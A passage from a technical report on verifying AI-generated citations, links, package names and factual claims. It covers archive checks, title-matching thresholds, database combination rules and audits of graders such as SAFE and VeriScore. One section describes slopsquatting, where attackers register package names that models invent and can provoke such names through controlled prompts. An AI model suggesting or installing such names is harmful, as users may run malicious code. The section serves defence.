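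For each verdict, the verifier should store the query, the source, the time, the status code and the full record returned, along with its own version number. If a reference passes in May and fails in October, comparing the stored records shows whether the database or the matching rules changed. The abstain rule in the sample specification depends on this history. Even careful projects omit some of these details. Of the 42 results files that Kim and colleagues released, three include the time of the run and a fingerprint of the test data, and none records the version of the tool. Storing records also can't keep a hosted language model inside the verifier from changing, since its provider may change it without changing its name.

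### Dead links and invented links

A clear "not found" for a web address can mean either that the page has disappeared or that the model made up the address. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. If the page has disappeared, an archived copy can often replace the dead link, but an invented address casts doubt on the claim it was meant to support.

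Rao and colleagues use the Wayback Machine to separate stale links from hallucinated ones, calling a dead link stale if the archive has a copy and hallucinated if it doesn't. OpenAI's deep research system searches the web in several steps and writes long reports. About 10.1% of its links didn't work, but most of those were stale, and only 3.5% of all its links were dead with no archived copy. For Google's equivalent, 18.5% of links didn't work and 13.3% were missing from the archive.

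The archive is incomplete, however, so some of the missing pages may have been real. As a rough correction, suppose the archive holds 80% of the real pages that later disappear. The 6.6% of OpenAI's links that are dead but archived would then represent about 8.3% that were once real, reducing the invented share from 3.5% to 1.9%. At 65% coverage, almost none would be invented. Google's figure changes less, falling from 13.3% to 12% at 80% coverage.

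Gaps in the archive are even less likely to explain why none of the dead links from the four OpenAI models mentioned earlier had archived copies. The models' published rates imply about 110 dead links between them. If many of those pages had ever existed, the archive would almost certainly have saved a few.

Failed lookups complicate the counts further. In their main study, Rao and colleagues counted timeouts, connection errors and most error codes as links that didn't work, so a slow website missing from the archive could be counted as a hallucination. They made an exception for 403 responses, which often come from academic publishers that block automated requests. They also counted Reddit links as live after checking some by hand, because Reddit limits automated requests. In one test, 18% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, and counting them all as dead would have raised its share of links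 that didn't work from 8.5% to 26.7%.

The team then released a stricter tool, urlhealth, which consults the archive only after a 404 and labels other errors "unknown". About 20% of the links in one sample received that label. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these unknown links in an automated browser to see what was there:

| First response | Links re-tested | Opened normally | Blocked | Dead |
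|---|---|---|---|---|
| 403 (refused) | 383 | 15.9% | 83.8% | 0.3% |
| 429 (too many requests) | 110 | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Connection error | 65 | 21.5% | 30.8% | 47.7% |
| Other | 42 | 19.0% | 4.8% | 76.2% |

Only 11% of the 600 were dead, so a verifier that flagged every unknown link would have raised many false alarms. Passing them all would also be wrong. Rao and colleagues count blocked links as "not dead" because the website was clearly working, but a publisher that blocks robots may block them at every address, including those a model invented. A block therefore doesn't show whether the article exists, so the verifier should abstain.

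This also weakens the claim that the published rates of invented links are lower bounds. Rao and colleagues point out that leaving out the 403 responses may hide some invented links. However, failed connections and pages the archive never saved push the count up. They acknowledge the effect of the unsaved pages but don't estimate how many there are. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) avoids some of these errors by consulting the archive only after a 404 or 410 and leaving unclear cases undecided. It describes links without an archived copy as "likely, rather than definitively, hallucinated".

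A link that works may still be invented. Some websites return an ordinary page, often their home page, for any address, so a made-up link to such a site passes the check. The Wayback Machine may also have saved a copy of the page returned for that link. To catch such links, the verifier has to compare the page's title or text with what the citation describes.

### When a source confirms an invention

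An existence check can start passing an invented item if someone creates a real item with the same name. Suppose a model writes Python code that depends on a package that doesn't exist. The verifier looks it up in PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, finds nothing, and correctly flags the name. If someone then registers a package under that name, the verifier passes it, even though the model's output is no more accurate than before and the new package may contain malicious code.

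Security researchers call this slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Similar attacks predate AI-written code by more than a decade. In typosquatting, for instance, an attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package's name and waits for someone to make that typo. In slopsquatting, the wrong name comes from a language model. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) points out that an invented package name both misinforms and becomes a request to install something.

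Joseph Spracklen and colleagues presented *We Have a Package for You!*, an early large study of models inventing software packages, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeats a 2024 measurement with the same prompts on newer models and finds that the problem persists. How often it occurs depends heavily on the request. Raj and Sahu tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found invented packages in 0% to 10% of cases for routine tasks, and in 40% to 73% for prompts designed to provoke them. The higher range is a poor guide to everyday programming, but it shows that someone who controls part of a prompt could make an invented name much more likely.

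A name's presence in the registry doesn't prove that the package is safe, so Raj and Sahu add a second check. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, checks ten features of the package's name and registry entry for signs of risk. It can catch a name that someone has since registered, but it will also make mistakes. It may flag a new but legitimate package, for example, so its detection and false alarm rates need measuring too.

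If a package first appeared after the generator's training data ended, and the generator had no search tool, the model can't have learned about the package. A match is then either a coincidence or the work of someone who registered the name after a model invented it, so the verifier shouldn't pass the package because of the match. An older registration date doesn't prove that the package is safe, because someone may have registered a name that an earlier model invented. If a stored lookup from March returned nothing for a name and a package appears there in June, a person should review the package before anyone installs it.

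An organisation can avoid most of this risk by using its own list of approved packages as the source of record. The list will lack many legitimate packages, so a missing package should be reviewed rather than labelled fake. But outsiders can't add names to the list, so a match is far more informative than one in a public registry.

If a bibliographic index creates entries from other papers' reference lists, without a copy of each cited work, it could list fabricated papers as real, and a title search would then find them. For example, it could include the fabricated references that GPTZero reported in published NeurIPS papers. A verifier can guard against this by requiring either a record from the publisher or a copy of the paper, and abstaining if the only evidence is a citation in another paper.

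## Turning retrieved records into a verdict

Even when every lookup works, a verifier has only a few records, which may not describe the cited paper. The rule for turning those records into a verdict can matter more than the choice of databases. When Kim and colleagues kept the lookups the same and changed only the rule for combining their results, the false alarm rate ranged from 5% to 73%.

### Matching a reference to a record

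A database's ranking doesn't show whether the top result is the right paper. Crossref gives each candidate a relevance score, but the scale changes with the query, so the same score can mean a good match for one title and a bad match for another. *OC-AND* (2026), a test set for telling apart authors who share a name, uses a cutoff of 35 because that value gave the most correct decisions on labelled examples. Some records above the cutoff were still wrong, so the matching program also checks the year.

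A verifier therefore makes its own comparison. It first normalises the reference and the record by converting both to lower case and removing accents, punctuation and formatting commands. This removes differences that don't matter. *CiteAudit* similarly doesn't count capitalisation, minor formatting or missing page numbers as hallucinations if the paper is still identifiable.

Next, the verifier measures how similar the titles are. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of references in AI survey papers, uses a common formula:

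similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer title)

Here, "edits" is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. "Attention Is All You Want" has 25 characters, and changing "Want" to "Need" takes four substitutions, so the similarity is 84% (81% if spaces don't count). The audit classifies a similarity of 85% or more as valid, less than 50% as a phantom, and anything in between as "sloppy". The altered title is therefore sloppy, one percentage point short of valid.

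The same four edits in a 40-character title would give 90% similarity, so a percentage threshold allows more wrong words in longer titles. *GhostCite* (2026), a large study of citation validity, sets its threshold at 90% and estimates that this lets one or two words differ in a long title.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compares three thresholds on 115 model-written citations that people had checked by hand. Its published figures imply that 34 of the citations were real and 81 were invented:

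| Title threshold | Invented citations passed (of 81) | Real citations rejected (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 1 |
| 90% | 8 | 3 |
| 95% | 5 or 6 | 6 |

The study used a 90% cutoff, which was as accurate overall as 95% and rejected fewer real citations. But 70% of the citations in this sample were invented. If only 2% were invented, rejecting real ones would matter much more, and an 80% cutoff might be better. The sample has too few real citations to tell whether it would be.

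*HalluCiteChecker* (2026) also uses a 90% threshold. It compares titles with stored copies of three databases that mainly cover computer science and related fields. A paper from another field may have no matching record in these databases, whatever the threshold.

### What title thresholds get wrong

Strict similarity thresholds reject real papers cited under a shortened or slightly different title. A reference that gives only "GhostCite" as the title scores 10%, because it matches 9 of the full title's 90 characters. Comparing only the words before the colon fixes this, but some unrelated papers share a main title, so the authors must match too.

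Translated titles are harder to match. Einstein's "Zur Elektrodynamik bewegter Körper" and "On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies" are the same paper, but their similarity is far below 80%. A threshold low enough to match them would also accept many invented titles. The verifier has to identify the paper by its DOI or by its authors, journal, volume and page, and should abstain if it can't.

Years also vary for legitimate reasons. A preprint may appear in 2022 and the journal version in 2023, and the online and print editions of an article can have different years. On one set of references, Kim and colleagues traced bibtex-updater's 13 false alarms to such differences in years and to strict matching of subtitles and punctuation. Allowing a one-year difference avoids some of these false alarms but also accepts some wrong years.

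Loose thresholds accept titles that only nearly match, and even an exact title match can't detect a real paper attributed to the wrong people. *GhostCite* found that 0.4% of references in real papers had a title similarity of 90% or less, compared with 50.3% of model-written ones. The other half of the model-written references had titles close to those of real papers, but the comparison doesn't show whether their authors and venues were correct.

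### Identify the paper first, then check each field

As the "Want" and "Need" example showed, a combined score is better for finding the paper than for checking its details. Kim and colleagues' bibtex-updater gives the title 70% of the weight and the authors 30%. It scores the authors by dividing the number of shared names by the number of distinct names across both lists. A reference with the right title and entirely wrong authors scores 0.70, which may be enough to find the real paper. The tool then compares the DOI, title, authors, year and venue separately, so a perfect title can't make up for the wrong authors.

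The checker flagged 98.5% of the swapped author lists in the main benchmark. On references written by ChatGPT, it flagged only 3 of 12, because it found the real papers by title but failed to act on the wrong authors. Each field's check therefore needs its own test.

A checker also needs a rule for missing fields. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which checks references against Semantic Scholar, replaces the score for a missing author list or venue with the title score, so a missing author list does not lower the total as a mismatched one would. This is fair to incomplete references, but it means that a reference with only a title can pass if the title matches.

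Programs that link references to records can accept looser matches, because they only have to find the intended paper. The matching tool in *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata* (2025) gives 14 points for an identical title and 10 for one that is 75% similar.

Some cases will fall near any cutoff. *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020) checked how many matches between databases its procedure had missed. In eight cases, the procedure had found a candidate but rejected it for scoring below 30, and six of those scored between 25 and 30. A verifier can abstain when a score is close to the cutoff.

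### Combining several databases

Suppose three databases hold 90%, 80% and 70% of real papers, and their gaps are independent. Then 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 50.4% of real papers will be in all three. A verifier that flags a reference when any database lacks it will flag the other 49.6%. If it flags only references missing from all three, it will flag 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.6% of real papers.

In practice, the gaps overlap. A new paper, a paper without a DOI or an article in a small regional journal is likely to be missing from several indexes at once. Some databases also copy from one another, as OpenAlex does from Crossref, so they can share omissions. If the verifier extracts the title badly, every search may fail for the same reason. The table compares independent gaps with the opposite extreme, in which any paper missing from a larger database is also missing from the smaller ones:

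| Flag a real paper if it is missing from | Independent gaps | Completely overlapping gaps |
|---|---|---|
| at least one database | 49.6% | 30% |
| at least two | 9.8% | 20% |
| all three | 0.6% | 10% |

Overlap makes the first rule less harmful and the last one much less safe than the simple multiplication suggests.

Kim and colleagues tested all three rules by searching for 1,119 references in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. A database counted as confirming a reference if it returned a title at least 85% similar:

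| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database misses | 0.835 | 0.729 |
| Flag if at least two miss | 0.417 | 0.201 |
| Flag if all three miss | 0.251 | 0.049 |

The first rule catches most faulty references, but mainly because it flags most references of any kind. The false alarm rates also show that the databases tend to miss the same valid references. The rates sum to 0.979, which is the average number of databases that missed a valid reference. If the databases missed references independently, at most 3.5% of valid references would be missing from all three, since (0.979 / 3)³ = 0.035, but the measured figure was 4.9%. False alarms may be more common in ordinary bibliographies, because the benchmark's builders generally accepted a reference as valid only after finding its title in at least two databases.

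A checker can also reduce false alarms by accepting weaker evidence that a paper exists. In its Google Scholar search, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* also accepts consistent evidence that others have cited a work with the same title. This avoids flagging some obscure but real works, but it risks confirming invented ones, as already described.

### Absence and contradiction

The rule that flags a reference only when a search finds no match in any of the three databases caught just a quarter of the faulty references. Ten of the 14 error types in HALLMARK normally keep a real paper's title, so a title search finds that paper and the rule doesn't flag the reference.

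The verifier also has to look for contradictions. If Crossref has the paper but lists different authors, that is evidence against the reference, even if the other databases have no record of it. But the contradiction counts only if the record describes the cited paper. If the title is as common as "Introduction", different authors may mean that the search found the wrong work, so the verifier should look for a better match before flagging the reference.

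Kim and colleagues' bibtex-updater flags a reference if none of its databases has the paper or if a matching record contradicts the details. It detected 82.0% of faulty references, and its false alarm rate of 5.1% was almost the same as that of the strictest rule in the table. The tool also uses different databases and a different matcher, so the contradiction check may not account for all of the improvement.

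### Giving a language model the databases

A language model could in principle weigh this evidence better than fixed rules. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up to five lookups per reference, using either separate databases or bibtex-updater as a single tool:

| Verifier | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Median time per reference | Estimated model cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
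| GPT-5.1 from memory | 0.837 | 0.411 | 2.0 s | $1.55 |
| GPT-5.1 with databases | 0.967 | 0.478 | 9.2 s | $5.61 |
| GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater | 0.980 | 0.470 | 6.3 s | $3.42 |
| Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 0.916 | 0.161 | 7.3 s | $3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | 0.990 | 0.431 | 9.6 s | $13.25 |

With tools, both models caught nearly every faulty reference, but they also flagged almost half of the valid ones. The two Sonnet rows aren't directly comparable, because the hosted model's behaviour changed between the test with the tool in May and the test from memory in September. In May, Sonnet's false alarm rate from memory was 12.7%. The tool more than tripled that rate and raised the detection rate from 78.1% to 99.0%.

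According to Kim and colleagues, a model told to cross-check databases tends to flag a reference as soon as one search finds nothing. In effect, it applies the "any miss" rule. This explanation fits GPT-5.1's results with separate databases, although that model already flagged 41% of valid references when working from memory.

This explanation fits Sonnet less well, because Sonnet's only tool had already combined the databases. Unclear results from the tool may explain some of Sonnet's false alarms. But bibtex-updater alone verified all but about 75 of the 513 valid references, whereas Sonnet flagged about 221. Either Sonnet overruled the tool on many real papers, or the tool returned different results in that run. The prompt did tell Sonnet to use its own judgment if a verified reference still looked suspicious.

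The same kind of system did much better on 341 references to journal articles written by ChatGPT, which William Walters and Esther Wilder had checked by hand for a 2023 study. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater detected 97.5% of the faulty references, and its false alarm rate was 4.5%, compared with 47.0% on the machine-learning references.

Kim and colleagues point out that databases index these articles well, so the tool rarely returned an unclear partial match. Differences among the machine-learning conferences support this. On average, verifiers flagged 32% to 44% of the valid references from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, none of which had DOIs, compared with 9% from CVPR and 13% from AAAI, all of which had DOIs. One tool-using system's false alarm rates differed by 94 percentage points between two conferences.

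Other differences may have contributed. The model abstained on 22 of the 341 references but on none of the machine-learning references, and abstentions don't count towards its rates. Access keys for OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar may also have prevented failed lookups. Kim and colleagues didn't record how often the databases responded in each run, so nobody can separate these effects.

### Rules first, then a model

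Kim and colleagues tested a two-stage cascade. The rules in bibtex-updater check each reference first, and Sonnet 4.6 then judges any they leave undecided, using up to five tool calls. On the same 1,119 references as before, the cascade detected 99.0% of the faulty ones, with a false alarm rate of 3.7%. This is probably a best-case result, because the rules were developed alongside the benchmark.

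The rules flagged 384 references, passed 498 and sent 237 to Sonnet. Sonnet flagged 151 of those, passed 2 and left 84 undecided. Because the headline figures count the 84 as flags, flagging all 237 without calling the model would have changed only two verdicts and given almost the same rates. Sonnet did reduce the number of undecided references from 237 to 84.

The model mattered far more on the biomedical references mentioned earlier, where the rules left 108 of the 152 valid ones undecided and flagged about 17. Flagging everything undecided would have given a false alarm rate of 82%. Using Sonnet as the second stage gave a false alarm rate of 18.9% and raised the detection rate from 77.7% to 97.5%. A second stage is therefore most useful when many of the undecided items are correct, which is probably the case in ordinary bibliographies with few errors.

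Not letting the model decide clear cases also prevents it from overruling good evidence. In another test, GPT-5.1 received bibtex-updater's findings for every reference and made the final decision. It flagged only 48% of swapped author lists, while the tool alone flagged 98.5%. Its overall false alarm rate was 14.4%, nearly three times the tool's.

Kim and colleagues give no cost for the two-stage design, but their other figures allow an estimate. The rules take about 2.4 seconds per reference and need no paid model. If the 21% of references that reach Sonnet each cost as much as in the single-stage test, the total is about $2.80 per 1,000 references, compared with $13.25 if every reference goes to the model. The average time would be about 4.4 seconds, and a reference that needed both stages would take about 12 seconds. The undecided cases are harder than average, so the real figures could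 be higher. For a conference with 500,000 references, the estimated model cost falls from about $6,600 to $1,400.

### What to do with undecided items

Some references will remain undecided, and the verifier's operator can count them as passes, count them as flags or send them to a person. When bibtex-updater ran alone on the machine-learning references, it left 14% undecided. Applying its rates to 1,000 references of which 20 are wrong gives these approximate results:

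| Undecided references become | Wrong references flagged | Correct references flagged | Sent to a person as undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 16 | 50 | 0 |
| Flags | 20 | 137 | 0 |
| Cases for a person | 16 | 50 | 90, of which 3 are wrong |

Passing the 90 references for which the tool found no usable record keeps false alarms down but misses about four of the 20 errors. It also gives those references the same label as the ones the tool verified. Marking them "not verified" in the report avoids this, even if nobody checks them.

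Also flagging references the tool can't confirm catches nearly every error, but the share of flags that are right falls from 25% to 13%. This could suit an author checking a bibliography before submission, who can quickly look up each paper. It is a poor basis for accusing someone of inventing references, because most of the added flags are for real papers the tool couldn't confirm.

Someone who reviews both the flags and the undecided cases checks about 157 references in this example, the same number as when the verifier flags everything undecided. Keeping the groups separate lets the reviewer start with the 66 flags, a quarter of which are real errors, before checking the 90 undecided references, of which about one in 30 is an error. Kim and colleagues recommend sending a reference to a person if only one database lacks it.

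### One reference through both stages

Suppose a bibliography correctly cites a 2023 workshop paper by four authors, "Reading Maps with Small Models: A Field Study", but gives no DOI. The verifier lowercases the title, removes the colon and searches Crossref, DBLP and Semantic Scholar. All three respond normally. Crossref and DBLP have no similar title, while Semantic Scholar has a 2022 preprint called "Reading Maps with Small Models".

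A verifier that flags a paper whenever any database search misses it would already have flagged this real one. Comparing titles doesn't help at first either, because the preprint's title has 30 characters and the cited one has 44, so they are only 68% similar. With an 80% threshold, the verifier would reject the preprint, treat the paper as missing from all three databases and flag it.

This verifier also compares the words before the colon, and those match exactly, so it keeps the preprint as a candidate and checks the other fields. All four authors match, and a one-year gap between a preprint and its published version is normal. If the record had listed four different authors and no better candidate had turned up, the rules would have flagged the reference without calling a model.

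The venue is still uncertain because the preprint's record doesn't show that the workshop accepted the paper. The rules abstain and pass the reference to the second stage with the records found so far. The model searches OpenAlex and arXiv but finds only the same preprint. Under its instructions, a missing record is not a contradiction, so it also abstains.

A reviewer then receives the reference, the preprint's record and a list of the searches. The workshop's online programme lists the paper under its full title with the same four authors, so the reviewer accepts the reference.

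## Checking free-text claims with web search and a language model

A verifier can compare the author list and year in a bibliography entry with a database record. There may be no single database that covers a sentence in a biography, so the verifier has to search the web and interpret what it finds. Most systems of this kind split the text into claims, write search queries for each one, retrieve some pages and use a language model to check whether those pages support the claim.

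### From a claim to a verdict

Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, built a simple program that finds sources for statements in Wikidata, a public database that supports Wikipedia. To check the statement that Václav Havel, the former Czech president, had received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize, the program searched Google for the words of the statement and kept the top five results. Two were PDF files, which it couldn't read. It split the other three pages into paragraphs and had Llama 3 70B, an open model, classify each one separately as direct proof, some indication or no support. Only direct proof counted. Two of the pages, both announcing later winners, confirmed that Havel had received the prize. The check took about 15 seconds.

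Every step can introduce its own kind of error:

| Step | What can go wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text | The splitter drops a qualification or skips a claim | False alarm, or an error that nobody checks |
| Discard irrelevant claims | The filter removes a claim that matters | An error that nobody checks |
| Write the query | The query confuses two people with the same name | False alarm or missed error |
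| Retrieve pages | The best page is blocked, unreadable or ranked too low | False alarm, if the verifier flags what it can't confirm |
| Read the results | A short excerpt leaves out the sentence that matters | False alarm or missed error |
| Judge support | The model accepts evidence for half of the claim, or doesn't recognise a paraphrase | Missed error or false alarm |
| Combine the verdicts | One mistaken "yes" outweighs every other paragraph | Missed error |

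The verifier becomes more likely to pass a false claim as it reads more text. Suppose the model wrongly accepts one in 200 irrelevant paragraphs as support, and the verifier passes a claim as soon as the model accepts any paragraph. If the mistakes are independent, a false claim has a 39% chance of passing after the verifier reads 100 irrelevant paragraphs.

Adam and Kliegr also tested the judging step without a search. They gave the model 3,438 biomedical statements, half of them true, with the research abstracts that should support them. It confirmed 764 of the 1,719 true statements and 107 of the false ones. In many of the wrong confirmations, the abstract supported only part of the statement. The model also rejected true statements when the abstract used a slightly different name for the subject.

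A verifier that flagged every statement the model didn't confirm would catch 94% of false statements but also flag 56% of true ones. If one statement in ten were false, 98% of the passed statements would be true, but only 16% of the flagged statements would be false. It would be better for the verifier to flag only statements that a source contradicts and abstain on the other unconfirmed ones.

### SAFE and agreement with human annotators

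Wei and colleagues released SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. It was meant to score long answers on any topic, whereas an earlier method, FActScore, worked only for biographies. SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into individual facts, rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone, and discard facts irrelevant to the question. It then sends Google five queries about each remaining fact and uses the model to check whether the results support that fact.

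Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on about 16,000 facts that crowd workers had already labelled. SAFE's labels matched the crowd workers' on 72% of them. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76.

These figures don't give SAFE's accuracy, because the second check left out the facts on which SAFE and the crowd agreed. If every agreed label was right, SAFE was right on 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76 = 93% of the facts. If a tenth of the agreed labels were wrong, the figure falls to 86%. SAFE and the crowd could easily make the same mistake about, say, a popular myth. The crowd workers had also judged the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the whole web, so some disagreements may have come from differences in evidence rather than judgment.

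Later work found weaknesses in several of SAFE's steps. SAFE uses only the short excerpts on Google's results page, which often lack context, and its five queries often return the same material. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which repetitive and misleading excerpts led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. Another checker, BAFE, sends one query and processes the top five results more carefully. It judged this claim correctly and agreed better with human annotators overall.

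*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audits VeriScore, a successor to SAFE. VeriScore has no relevance filter because its designers argued that SAFE's filter removed many claims worth checking. It uses the surrounding sentences as context to extract only verifiable claims, then checks each against ten search results.

Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where their labels matched, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted (its pass reliability) but only 65% of those it rejected (its flag precision). The low flag precision fits the fact that VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it.

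This can make a model look much worse than it is. In the same study, biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, contained 27.6 claims on average, and VeriScore accepted 12.0 of them. If the audit's percentages hold for these biographies, about 17 claims per biography were supported.

A checker's score also depends heavily on the source of evidence, so it means little unless that source is reported with it. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the models' ranking changed. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

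Without a relevance filter, however, an answer can score well by including true statements that don't address the question. Adding a filter lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points for biographies and 11 to 15 points for general questions. But the researchers judged that the filter was correct for only 55% of the claims it removed, which suggests that VeriScore's designers had reason to worry about filtering.

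Even the treatment of answers without claims can change a score. One of the trained models in the study tended to reply in a single word, which left VeriScore with nothing to check. On the general questions, this model scored 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when they were left out.

### How AI laboratories grade factual claims

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two graders with web access. One looks for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's chart gives these results, with browsing on:

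| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column is useful because a model can reduce its errors by making fewer claims. Both GPT-5 models made slightly fewer correct claims than the models they replaced, but their errors fell much more.

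To check this grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in the grader.

The 75% agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the claims. The grader found errors in at most 12.9% of claims in the table. If the sample resembled those answers, claims that people thought wrong and the grader accepted would make up at least 12 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement. Unless the two agreed on almost no errors, people would then have reported more errors than the grader, which doesn't fit OpenAI's description. The sample probably contained an unusually large share of claims that the grader had marked as wrong, or people could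 leave claims undecided. Either way, the agreement figure can't show how many errors the grader misses in ordinary conversations.

Some disagreement is normal for this kind of work. The two researchers who audited VeriScore agreed on only 78% of the claims, so 75% may be respectable. But with this much disagreement, a difference of a few percentage points between two models could come from the grader.

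Reviewing only the disagreements can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) tests AI agents that search the web, using automated judges that break each evaluation into small checks. Human evaluators repeated 720 of these checks. An experienced developer of such judges then reviewed the disagreements and discussed possible mistakes with the evaluator. The review attributed 27 disagreements to human error, one to an inconsistent source and seven to the judge, for a reported correctness rate of 99.03%. These counts imply that the humans and the judge agreed on about 95% of the checks before the review. The human errors may well have been real, since long answers are tiring to check. But the reviewer couldn't find checks that both the human and the judge had got wrong, and knew which of them had given each verdict.

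OpenAI's other grader checks answers to prompts from two public tests, FActScore and LongFact. The o3 model lists the relevant claims in an answer, and the program divides them into batches of ten. A separate copy of o3 then researches each batch, with up to three searches per claim, and labels every claim true, false or unsure. It must also list the web addresses and excerpts it used. A claim counts as false only if the evidence contradicts both the extracted claim and the original answer. This rule guards against errors made when extracting claims, such as leaving out the words "in mice".

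The error rate depends on how "unsure" claims are counted. If 85 of 100 claims are labeled true, 5 false and 10 unsure, the error rate is 5% of all claims, 5.6% if unsure claims are excluded, or 15% if they count as errors. The 75% agreement figure applies to the ChatGPT grader, so it doesn't measure the o3 grader's accuracy.

System cards from 2026 also use other methods. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has a section on hallucinations in cases that users reported. Such cases show whether a new model fixes errors that people noticed, but not how common errors are overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in its discussion of safety benchmarks, that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because graders and datasets change. The same caution should apply to hallucination rates.

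Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's factual recall without web search. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card, graders marked each answer correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the main score subtracted incorrect answers from correct ones. On an internal set of hard questions, 60.1% of answers were correct and 12.9% were uncertain, which leaves 27% incorrect and a net score of about 33. Answers to fixed questions are much easier to grade than long, open-ended text, but they don't show how often a model makes mistakes when it writes such text.

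### A fixed check beside a model's review

Web search is a poor substitute for a specialised database when one exists. In *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment*, Sokolova, Kosenkov and colleagues (2025) tested this with 720 multiple-choice questions about genes, proteins and drugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 53.7% correctly from memory and did no better overall with web search (52.4%). The researchers' own system, Alvessa, answered 96.4% correctly by querying biological databases. They built the questions from database files, which favours a system with access to the same kind of data.

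For longer answers, Alvessa adds a verifier that combines fixed rules with a language model. The rules check that each cited document exists and that every identifier in a statement, such as the code for a genetic variant, appears in the evidence cited for that statement. This is stricter than BIOGEN's measure, which accepted any correctly formatted identifier. The language model compares each statement with its evidence and labels the statement supported, partly supported, unsupported or speculative.

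If either check fails, Alvessa downgrades the statement to partly supported or unsupported. The model also passes or fails the whole answer, but an answer fails automatically if 30% or more of its statements are unsupported. Alvessa sends a failed answer back to the writing model with comments, for a limited number of attempts. GeneAgent, another genomics system, also revises its text after checking it.

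Letting either check downgrade a statement catches more errors but also adds false alarms. If the rules wrongly reject 2% of sound statements and the model independently rejects 5%, together they reject 6.9%. If each rejection counts as "unsupported", the 30% rule affects short answers most. An answer with three sound statements has a 19% chance of failing, because one rejection is enough. With ten sound statements, the chance is under 3%. But a ten-statement answer with two invented identifiers also stays below the limit, so only the model's overall judgment can fail it, although readers can still see the label on each statement.

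Sokolova and colleagues tested the verifier by having a language model plant errors in finished answers. The verifier caught all the contradictions and all the altered identifiers, 92.3% of the overstatements and 92.1% of the wrong numbers. A version without access to the evidence caught only 61.3% of the altered identifiers and 13.2% of the wrong numbers. A wrong number usually looks as plausible as the right one, so the verifier needs the evidence to tell them apart.

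These results measure only error detection, so a verifier that also rejected many correct statements could score just as well. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, because each conflicts with evidence the verifier was given.

### Should a language model judge at all?

One view is that ordinary code should do as much of the checking as possible, because people can trace and repeat its decisions. If a rule rejects an identifier, anyone can check the record to see why. Language models are less consistent. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half. In a separate test of short answers, replacing the judge with another model changed up to a third of the labels on one set of questions. A model can also overturn a rule's correct result, as GPT-5.1 did with many of the swapped author lists that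 bibtex-updater had caught.

But a rule can also be wrong every time. The weighted title score described earlier passes "Attention Is All You Want" on every run, so repeating the check won't reveal the mistake. Rules also can't detect whether a passage supports a statement in different words. Alvessa's identifier check would pass a sentence that links a variant to the wrong disease, as long as the variant's code appeared in the evidence.

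The main reason to use a model as a judge is that it can compare the strength of a claim with the strength of the evidence. The overstatements that Alvessa caught contained no invented identifiers, so checking identifiers would not have found them. Larger models also seem to make this comparison better than older, specialised ones. On the biomedical statements, Adam and Kliegr compared Llama 3 with a small model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, the small model confirmed 6% of the true statements, compared with 44% for Llama 3. About nine in ten of each model's confirmations were right.

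Better scoring methods can make model judges somewhat more reliable. Usually a judge gives one whole-number score, so two attempts at a task often tie. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible score. If it gives a 60% chance to a score of 15 and a 40% chance to 14, the method records 14.6 instead of 15. They tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to tell successful attempts at computer tasks from failed ones:

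| Change to the judge | Correct comparisons before | Correct comparisons after |
|---|---|---|
| A scale with 20 levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Averaging 16 evaluations | 74.7% | 77.4% |
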